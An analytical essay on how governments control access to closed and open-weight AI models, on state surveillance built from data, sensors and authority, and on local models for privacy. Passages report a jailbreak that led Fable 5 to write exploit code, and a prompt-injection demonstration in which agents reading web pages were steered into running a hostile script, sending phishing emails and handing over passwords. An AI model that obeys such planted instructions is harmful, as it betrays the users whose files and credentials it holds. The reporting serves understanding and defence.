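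A more efficient method would also help people with many chips. They could train a far larger model, or run a hundred times as many copies, for the same money. So the ratio between budgets would again stay the same. But if more compute stopped making models much better, most of the advantage of owning a million chips would disappear, and AI would become much more like the rifle.

The benefit would also depend on who knew about the method. Anyone can copy a published algorithm as easily as a file of weights, but developers have good reason to keep such discoveries secret. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

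## How governments control access to models

In 2026 US officials wanted to restrict two powerful AI models on national security grounds. In June they ordered Anthropic to limit access to Claude Fable 5, a closed American model, and every customer lost access the same day. In July they looked for ways to restrict Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, but by late October they had done much less. Open weights explain part of the difference, but K3's developer also doesn't take orders from the US government.

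### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two versions on June 9: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was meant for everybody, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, which had received Mythos Preview in April. On June 12 the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

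The order rested on export controls, which restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners. It did not formally restrict Americans' access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check nationality. If companies adopt such checks, people will have to identify themselves to use the best closed models.

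The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

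Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, several of them, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order took a product away from its users, but attackers could still find and exploit the vulnerabilities with other models. Anthropic also argued that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process. These claims come from a company that wanted its product back, and the government's case is much less well documented.

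On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. Anthropic did not call these promises conditions of the model's return.

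Besides restricting Anthropic's models, the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

### The debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after launching the model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Until then, Kimi K3 was as closed as Fable 5, and officials in Washington spent much of that time arguing about what to do.

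Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (July 20, 2026) described a campaign against Chinese models that stopped short of a ban. Its sources described procurement rules, public pressure on American companies that use the models, and threats to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. One source called this approach "slower and more durable." Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* said downloadable weights could make a ban almost impossible to enforce.

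The Entity List's main legal effect is to restrict what people may export to a listed company. The technology site Notebookcheck describes it more broadly, as a blocklist of companies that American firms may deal with only under a special license. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, but would not in itself forbid anyone to run a model file they already had. The threat of listing works mainly because large companies avoid anyone on the list.

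Within days the White House softened its tone. On July 23 the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than other frontier models. A day later, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted to preserve open AI development while taking a hard line on China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director who had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, was by then publicly defending open models. Notebookcheck stressed that there was still no executive order, regulation or ban. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House's AI framework left out open models. The framework relies on voluntary cooperation from developers, which is hard to ask of companies in a rival country.

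Outside the government, Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argued for restricting Chinese models as part of a wider policy on testing and standards. A reply in the same publication, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposed allowing any model onto the American market, including Chinese open-weight models, if it passed safety tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Either policy could bind a company that sells access to a model, but would do little about someone who downloaded the weights before the model failed a test.

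The binding order that followed concerned a different Chinese company, DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security told 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' applications built on its technology. The order dated from late July, but the notice became public on October 19, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. It may have changed little in practice, since ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek. The order does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026), and even inside the government it will be hard to trace every application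 that contains the model.

Washington also pressured the developers. In a September 8 advisory, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In an October statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry protested the DeepSeek order and recent US sanctions on Chinese companies accused of stealing trade secrets. Sanctions may make a developer's next model harder to produce, but they don't affect the copies of K3 that people already have.

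Because K3 was both open and foreign, its case doesn't show how much protection open weights alone provide. An American open-weight model such as Meta's Muse Glimmer would be a better test. The government could order Meta to delete its download page and publish nothing more, and Meta would probably comply as fast as Anthropic did. But copies already downloaded would keep running, whereas Fable 5 stopped working for everyone.

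### Five points of control

A government can try to cut people off from a model by targeting its developer, the companies that host it, the sites that distribute it, the supply of chips, or the people and organizations that use it. Publishing the weights weakens some of these controls much more than others.

| Point of control | Closed model | Open-weight model, once public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | One order can stop all use | An order can stop only future versions and the developer's own service |
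| Hosting company | An order can close accounts, and few other hosts have the model | An order can close accounts, but users can look for another host |
| Download site | There is no public file to remove | The site can delete its copy, but others remain |
| Chips | Shortages limit training and service | Shortages limit hosts and future models, with little effect on existing home computers |
| Buyers | A ban is fairly easy to enforce through the developer's records | A ban works on agencies and large companies, but hardly on private users |

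When a model's weights are published, its developer loses the most control. After Moonshot published K3's weights, it could no longer do what Anthropic did in June, even if both the American and Chinese governments had asked it to. Download sites also give governments only weak control. Hugging Face is based in New York and would have to obey an American order, but Chinese platforms distribute models too, and anyone with a private copy can start a new source.

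K3 is too big for home hardware, so most people who use it send their requests to a hosting company's machines. A government can locate that company, freeze its bank account and prosecute its staff. If the US government ordered every American host to drop K3, most American users would lose access to it, even if keeping the weights stayed legal.

A government might not need to order hosts to drop a model. If a law made hosts liable for damage their customers did with a model, many would probably drop the riskier ones. Since competing hosts sell access to the same weights, none of them can charge much more than its costs, and one large lawsuit could wipe out the profit from thousands of customers. K3's license also requires large hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. The US government could forbid such agreements, and Beijing could tell Moonshot not to sign them.

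Users would have ways around this. They could turn to a foreign host, unless their government blocked its website or stopped the payments. A university or a group of friends could buy a server together, although anyone who runs one for hundreds of people is also a host, and an inspector can find the server. Or they could run a smaller model at home, which is the hardest option for a state to stop but means giving up a good deal of capability.

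Chip controls affect both those who host models and those who develop them, and they keep working after a model is released. In July the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were getting advanced American chips, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. Talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were still preliminary.

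### China's permission

Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so people everywhere also depend on the Chinese government to keep allowing these releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has long insisted on both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Also in July, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

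On October 16, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defense or critical information systems. Other technologies would need an export license. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that these could include models with two trillion parameters or more, such as K3.

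Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) confirms that the proposed restrictions would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The exemption would cover K3, because its weights are already public and a ban on exporting it would achieve nothing. It doesn't guarantee that a developer may publish a new model, because that model is not yet public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Developers would still need a license, which the government could refuse.

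The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and paid connections, even to models that contain restricted technology. China would therefore control the transfer of a model but not its use as a service, whereas the American order in June treated a foreigner's use of a service as an export. For people who worry about being cut off, the Chinese rule exempts the wrong kind of access, because someone abroad could use a Chinese model only while its developer and Beijing allowed it, and releasing weights, which nobody could take back, would need approval.

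The rules have not stopped releases so far. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since October 16, and the public could comment on the draft until November 15. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account affiliated with state television as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration for open releases by October 22. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4. If Beijing started refusing permission, people would keep the models they had, but the best American open-weight models are well behind the Chinese ones.

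### What happened with encryption

The United States had already tried to control software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a license to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into computers. The government lifted most of its encryption export restrictions in 2000.

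US export controls on encryption did not stop the program PGP from spreading abroad, but they constrained companies for years. Browser makers obeyed the law by giving foreign customers versions with deliberately weak encryption. Governments could similarly be able to control commercial services that run open-weight models but not private copies.

The comparison fails on computing power. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, so its users needed no host. Encryption also favors the weaker side enormously. An attacker who tries every possible key of *n* bits faces

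2ⁿ possible keys

so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the user's. An opponent with a thousand times as much computing power loses that whole advantage if the user adds ten bits to the key, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. No comparable trick lets a person with one copy of a model hold off an agency with a thousand copies. And a few programmers could write the next version of PGP, while the next K3 needs a company with a great many chips, which a government can find.

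The legal precedent is uncertain. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody can read a terabyte of model weights, so a court might treat weights differently. Encryption was also mainly defensive, while a model that finds software flaws can help attackers too. This gives a government a stronger argument for controlling the model, particularly after a disaster.

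### When a developer refuses the state

A developer of closed models can refuse a government as well as a citizen. Anthropic refused a government in February 2026, and less than four months later that government made it cut off its customers.

Anthropic already supplied the US military, but its contracts ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. It said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance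 violated fundamental rights.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the declaration in two courts. One of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

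In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. The Washington court refused to do the same on April 8, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic lost its military contracts but could still work for other agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

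On August 27, Lin issued a final ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics," as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which made little sense if officials really feared sabotage. On September 25, the Washington court voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the 2018 law. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the Pentagon's decision reasonable because a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

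So the government could not make Anthropic drop its two limits. But the company says the label cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage other developers from refusing. Its refusal also did not stop the Pentagon from buying another company's model. A developer's veto protects people only if its competitors refuse too, or if its model is so much better that the state cannot easily do without it. Anthropic's limit on surveillance also covered only Americans, so it did not protect people in other countries from being surveilled.

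The two disputes show that the government had more power than Anthropic. The government cut off public access to Fable 5 with one letter, while Anthropic spent more than half a year in court over its attempt to deny the government two uses of Claude.

A developer has no veto over what governments do with its open-weight models. A ministry that downloads K3 can use it for surveillance without asking Moonshot, and Moonshot would probably never find out. The Pentagon's complaint about Claude was similar to the argument advocates of open weights make on behalf of citizens, that nobody should depend on a tool whose maker can restrict it or switch it off. Government lawyers also complained that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An open-weight model is just as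 opaque, but an army can run it on its own servers, where the maker cannot interfere.

How much citizens lose when that veto disappears depends on the state they live under. The American government has many suppliers and great power over all of them, so open weights add little to what it can already get. A poorer dictatorship cannot train a frontier model, and an American company may refuse to sell it one. But if it can get a few servers, it can run K3, while its citizens can mostly run only smaller models.

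## What states add to a model: data, sensors and authority

Even if the citizens of a poor dictatorship had their own servers and ran the same model as their government, they could do much less with it. A model works only on the data somebody gives it, and its output has no effect until somebody acts on it. Governments collect data that citizens cannot get, and they employ people who act on the results. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes AI as giving everybody "more leverage on whatever assets and authority they currently have," and a government's assets include a monopoly on violence.

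### From a street camera to a knock on the door

In late 2022, crowds in Chinese cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid lockdowns. Some protesters covered their faces and had no contact with the police. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, write that the authorities tracked down even these people, visited them at home and warned them never to do it again. A visit like this comes at the end of a chain:

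1. Cameras, phones and official files record what people do.
2. Somebody links a record to a named person.
3. An analyst or a model infers something from it, such as that the person was at a protest.
4. An official decides what to do.
5. Officers carry out the decision.

A downloaded model mainly supplies inference. Citizens who have one still lack most of what a state adds to it, starting with sensors. China publishes no full count of its surveillance cameras, but outside estimates run to hundreds of millions. A citizen can film the street from a window but cannot get the footage from inside a police station.

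Facial-recognition software needs a collection of named photographs to identify someone. It turns a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for faces it already has. If those faces have no names attached, it can tell that two pictures show the same person but not who that person is. A state that issues identity cards has a photograph of almost every adult, while a citizen has only what people post online. That may be enough to identify a minister, but it is seldom enough to identify a plainclothes officer.

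An official's decision carries legal authority, including authority over what counts as an offense. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) discusses a new Chinese law that forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger argue that only AI could supply enough labor to enforce such a broad law, though they criticize many observers for simply assuming that the surveillance systems are ready. Prosecutors in Shanghai have an AI system that compiles evidence and can recommend a sentence, and Ryan and colleagues note that defense lawyers cannot see or challenge the model behind it. Having an equally good model of their own would not let defendants do either.

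After a system identifies a suspect, someone with the authority to make an arrest has to act. In 2020 a newspaper of China's Ministry of Public Security reported that a system in Hangzhou had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. A citizen who identified a corrupt official just as quickly could only report the official, perhaps to the official's own subordinates.

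### Records that governments join

*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), a blog post by journalists who used to work in China, reproduces screenshots from a 2018 Chinese police handbook. They show a system from Hunan province that logs hotel check-ins as they happen and lets a single officer look up a person's train journeys, flights, phone contacts and bank records. The system also warns officers when somebody it classes as high-risk arrives in their area. An officer needs a login and internal permission to use it, but no court order.

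The handbook describes joining these records by combining several of a person's details into one identifying code, which works even for people without a national ID number. Private companies have to supply data and have little room to refuse. The overview screen counts a district's "ethnic minorities" alongside former convicts and drug addicts. The handbook is old, but the journalists say police in Xinjiang and other sensitive areas often found them, and the people they had spoken to, surprisingly fast.

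Governments can build much of such a system for ordinary services. Pudong, a district of Shanghai, runs a "City Brain" that follows 150 indicators, including emergency calls, waste violations and the number of park visitors. By 2021 it had at least 290,000 cameras. A 2023 tender for one town in the district called for software to detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. Residents may well want the parking enforcement and clean streets, but the police get the crowd alarm from the same cameras. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals, many not yet carried out, to add satellite images, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services, and to use AI to predict incidents.

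American agencies also hold large collections of data. Banks must report suspicious-looking transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and must not tell the customer. According to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, FinCEN receives about 4 million of these reports a year and reads almost none of them, while agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) search the database about a million times a year. A bank's report on a customer can therefore end up in an immigration case.

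This system is less integrated than Hunan's, and it depends on agents knowing what to search for. A model could read all the reports and suggest names. If a year's 4 million reports average 1,000 words each, they come to about 5.2 billion tokens. Reading them would cost about $520 at 10 cents per million tokens, Patel's price for a good open model. Many citizens could afford that, but they can't legally see the reports, even those about themselves.

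### Why the parts multiply

If each part of the chain added a fixed amount of power, a free model would help a citizen as much as a government. But a failure at any step wastes the work of the others, so it makes more sense to multiply:

chance of success = *s* × *l* × *i* × *d* × *e*

Each letter stands for the chance that one step works, given that the earlier steps did. The steps are sensing, linking, inference, decision and enforcement. Suppose a government has an 80 percent chance at every step except inference, where it has 10 percent because its analysts can't look at most of the data. It then reaches about 4 percent of the people it is after. If a free model raises the chance at inference to 80 percent, the government reaches about 33 percent.

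Suppose a citizen trying to hold an abusive officer to account has a 10 percent chance at each of the other four steps. The same model raises the citizen's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000. The government and the citizen have both become eight times as effective, but the government reaches 29 more people out of every hundred, and the citizen still almost always fails.

These numbers are invented, and real steps overlap, since a good model also helps link messy records. Still, the calculation suggests that a free model most helps an organization that lacks only people to read its files, like FinCEN. A government gains less if it already employs enough analysts, or if its police are too weak to act on what they learn.

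### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether the parts work together comes from Chinese police purchases before the spread of language models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. It identified 7,837 companies that made facial-recognition AI and their 28,023 contracts with public security agencies.

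The study found that when unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area around a city, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, and purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by more than 0.4. Police hiring fell in the year after an AI purchase, and more of the new recruits got desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the technology reduced later protest. The police buy more AI where there is more unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. The economists got around this by using the weather, which the police don't control. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. If facial recognition reduces protest, weather that favors protest should lead to less unrest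 in places that already have more of the technology.

It did. In standard deviations, and with AI measured relative to the average prefecture, the main estimate was:

effect of favorable weather on unrest ≈ 0.92 − 0.23 × AI

An increase of one standard deviation in AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. When Beraja and colleagues replaced AI with the product of AI and camera purchases, an increase of the same size cut the effect by more than half, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone made no difference. We would expect these results if AI and cameras multiply each other's effects, because footage is of little use to the police until something can search it.

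AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security had no clear effect on unrest either. It came from the same industry, but police were not using it.

The study doesn't prove that the parts multiply exactly, because the economists did not test AI and cameras separately in the same calculation as the product of the two. The result for AI alone was also fairly uncertain. It reached only the 10 percent significance level in two of four versions. A count of contracts also cannot show what officers did with the software. Beraja and colleagues don't think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

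### How police data help companies

Governments also have data that improve the technology. A company that runs facial recognition for the police needs access to police footage, and it can use what it learns in other products. One contract with a city police department in Heilongjiang required a system that could handle at least 30 million faces.

To measure the value of such data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (*Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, 2022) compared companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person to those whose first contract came from a prefecture with few. Both groups got money and official connections from their contracts, so the main difference was the amount of footage. Over the next three years, the companies with more footage released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2 percent on their output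 before the contract. They also released about 2.9 more products for governments, an increase of 51.9 percent.

The companies with camera-rich contracts tended to be older and better funded. But the two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the result held when the economists controlled for these differences. In *AI-tocracy*, companies that won police contracts after local unrest also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

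So the footage that police provide leads to better tools for the police. Open weights give outsiders a finished model but not this footage. Some of the benefit reaches the public through commercial products, such as software that recognizes shoppers, but few citizens would consider that protection from the state.

### Open models in police stations and barracks

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and within weeks Chinese police began to announce that they were using it. In February, Hangzhou said its City Brain was using R1 to help process data, and police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said their DeepSeek system could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle features to help deploy officers. Ryan and colleagues found many similar announcements from local police that year.

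They also warn that officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of these capabilities may be little more than marketing. They think City Brains are still at an early stage in using such models. But the announcements at least suggest that a county police force can obtain a leading model as easily as a hobbyist can.

The evidence on China's army is thinner. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarizes a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose chairmen want wider restrictions on Chinese models. The report says the army uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber training and has explored running both, along with Kimi and MiniMax, on isolated internal networks. An isolated network cannot send requests to a developer's servers, so the army would need its own copy of the weights.

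Even without open weights, Chinese agencies could probably have obtained models. Baidu, for example, built the platform for the Pudong town under contract. Open weights matter more to a government that developers refuse to serve. Patel expects that if American companies refuse to help with mass surveillance in 2027, open models will be able to do the same work by 2028. The lag between open and closed models gives people little protection here, because describing what a camera shows doesn't take a frontier model.

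### The cost of watching every camera

Until recently, governments had far more video than people to watch it. Patel estimates what it would cost to have an open model look at every surveillance camera in the United States:

annual cost = cameras × images per day × 365 × cost per image

Patel assumes 100 million cameras and one image from each every ten seconds, or 8,640 images per camera a day. An image takes about 1,000 tokens, which cost a hundredth of a cent. The total is about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

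The result depends heavily on the inputs. The ACLU cites a calculation by Simon Willison that Google's Gemini could analyze 68,000 photographs for $1.68, about a quarter of Patel's cost per image. It also estimates that analyzing continuous video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. The table changes one part of the estimate at a time.

| Version | Per camera per year | 100 million cameras |
|---|---|---|
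| Patel's inputs | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| One image a minute | $53 | $5.3 billion |
| One image a second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| Willison's cost per image | $78 | $7.8 billion |
| Continuous video at 10 cents an hour | $876 | $88 billion |

A government could have a powerful system while watching only some of its cameras. With Patel's inputs, watching all 290,000 cameras in Pudong would cost about $91 million a year. Patel also expects the price to fall tenfold every year. That is much faster than the decline Mozilla measured for models of GPT-4's ability, but even at Mozilla's rate, the national total would fall to about $400 million after four years.

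The calculation covers only inference. Many American cameras belong to shops and households and don't send their pictures to the police. Someone would also have to deal with the alarms. One hundred million cameras would produce 864 billion images a day, so a model that wrongly flagged one in a million would raise 864,000 false alarms daily.

A household could afford $315 a year to have a model watch one camera. What it can't buy is access to the other 99,999,999.

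### Bad data and slow offices

Governments often use technology badly. NetAskari reports that many regional Chinese police officers lacked the training to enter data properly, and that facial-recognition cameras can fail. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the research organization RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralized authority over internal security without unifying the fragmented bureaucracy responsible for it. They see AI as a way to work around this fragmentation, but one that may create new vulnerabilities.

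*AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, calls AI a main driver of China's growing safety and reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025. A national total cannot show how much of that fall, if any, AI caused.

Bad data give people only limited protection from the state. If a system confuses two people with similar names, the police may question the wrong one, and the innocent person suffers most of the harm. A reporter who makes the same mistake about an official may lose a lawsuit or a job. Governments can therefore act on much weaker evidence than their critics can, unless courts penalize them for their errors.

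### Citizens as investigators

Citizens have one large advantage, which is that they far outnumber officials. A newspaper tracking the spending of a hundred ministers needs much less data than a government tracking a hundred million people. It also doesn't need the power to arrest anyone, because it can publish what it finds and leave the rest to voters, prosecutors and judges, if they are free to act.

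Stanley hopes that language models will let reporters and citizens search volumes of government data that used to overwhelm them. Researchers did similar work before such models were common. Beraja and colleagues went through almost three million Chinese government contracts and trained a neural network to sort the companies' software by customer and purpose. Ryan and colleagues used tenders and police posts on social media, and NetAskari's handbook was a university publication. Much of the public evidence about Chinese surveillance comes from documents published by Chinese institutions.

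Satellite images can help where a government publishes nothing. In 2020, reporters at BuzzFeed News used them to locate more than 260 fortified compounds in Xinjiang that appeared to be for detention, partly by checking places that a Chinese mapping site had blanked out. The reporters could publicize the locations but had no power to release anyone.

Surveillance systems can also leak what they record. Flock Safety sells AI cameras to American police forces and schools, and its Condor camera can pick out people and follow their movements. At least 60 of these cameras were found open to anyone on the internet, with live video and a month of recordings (WBUR, 2026). This gave the public a rare look at what the police can see, but it would also have let a stalker watch the same people.

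### Laws against joining and using data

Since the chain fails if any link does, a law can protect people without weakening anyone's model. It can stop an agency from collecting a record, combining it with others or acting on the result. The US Privacy Act of 1974, for example, generally bars federal agencies from sharing a person's records without consent, with exceptions that include one for law enforcement.

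Patel says that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with banks, phone companies and email providers, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. The first claim is too broad, because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. The case did not concern data that an agency buys from a broker.

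An agency can also read a law in its own favor. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the US government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency took this to cover practically every phone record in the country, since any of them might prove useful. A secret court approved the program. The public learned of it in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents to reporters, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later.

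## Local models against surveillance, censorship and manipulation

The National Security Agency could collect Americans' phone records only because phone companies had them. Many people now tell a chatbot about their illnesses, debts and political doubts, and the company that runs it gets a record of what they said. Someone who runs a model at home never gives a company that record. Supporters also hope local models can help people resist censorship and manipulation, but the evidence is more mixed.

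### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023. On May 13, 2025, a federal court ordered the company to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted, since they might contain evidence of copying. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* reports that the order covered even temporary chats and output sent to paying customers' software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The court reasoned that even short-lived data can become important once a lawsuit has begun, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

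OpenAI's duty to keep new records ended on September 26, under an agreement the court approved in October. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that the logs already saved remained available for the case and that OpenAI still had to keep records from certain accounts. OpenAI (2025) says that only a small legal and security team can access the data it still holds from April to September 2025, and that it has not given this data to the newspaper.

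For more than four months, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted, although hardly any of those users had anything to do with the dispute. The court only required OpenAI to preserve the records, but the police or another litigant can ask a court for records that exist. If the same people had used Muse Glimmer on their own computers, OpenAI would have had nothing to keep. A court could still demand the files on someone's computer, but it would have to do this one person at a time, and the person would usually know.

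### What still leaks

A local model does not stop a state from collecting camera footage, phone locations and bank records. It can also create a weakness, because its owner's questions and documents may all sit on one laptop. Police who seize the laptop while it is unlocked can read everything, and spyware can copy text from the screen. Even if someone avoids cloud chatbots, friends may paste that person's emails into one.

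Agents add to the danger because they read web pages and messages from strangers. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers asked OpenClaw, a popular agent program, to summarize some web pages. One of the pages contained instructions to download and run a hostile script. Buterin also quotes a finding that about 15 percent of the add-ons in one sample contained malicious instructions.

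Some open models are especially easy to hijack in this way. The US standards agency, NIST, found in 2025 that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. If someone gives such an agent access to their files, a criminal may be able to steal them even if no AI company ever sees them.

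### Sealed servers

People who want a larger model than they can run at home can instead use a server whose owner cannot see what it is processing. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that hides data from the rest of the machine. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that runs an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip in a protected mode and encrypts everything that passes between them.

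The user's computer agrees on a temporary encryption key with the server. The server's hardware then signs a statement identifying the program it is running, and the user's computer checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the user's computer sends an encrypted question, which only the server's protected area can decrypt, and gets back an encrypted answer. A customer could use Kimi K3 this way without letting the hosting company read the conversation.

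The customer has to trust the chipmaker, however, and Buterin warns that attackers regularly break this kind of hardware. The host may still see who is connecting and when. Buterin proposes hiding this by sending requests through networks that mix many users' traffic, and by using a payment method that doesn't identify the sender. Another technique, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. But it is so slow that, in Buterin's view, anyone who could afford to run a model this way could afford to run the same model at home.

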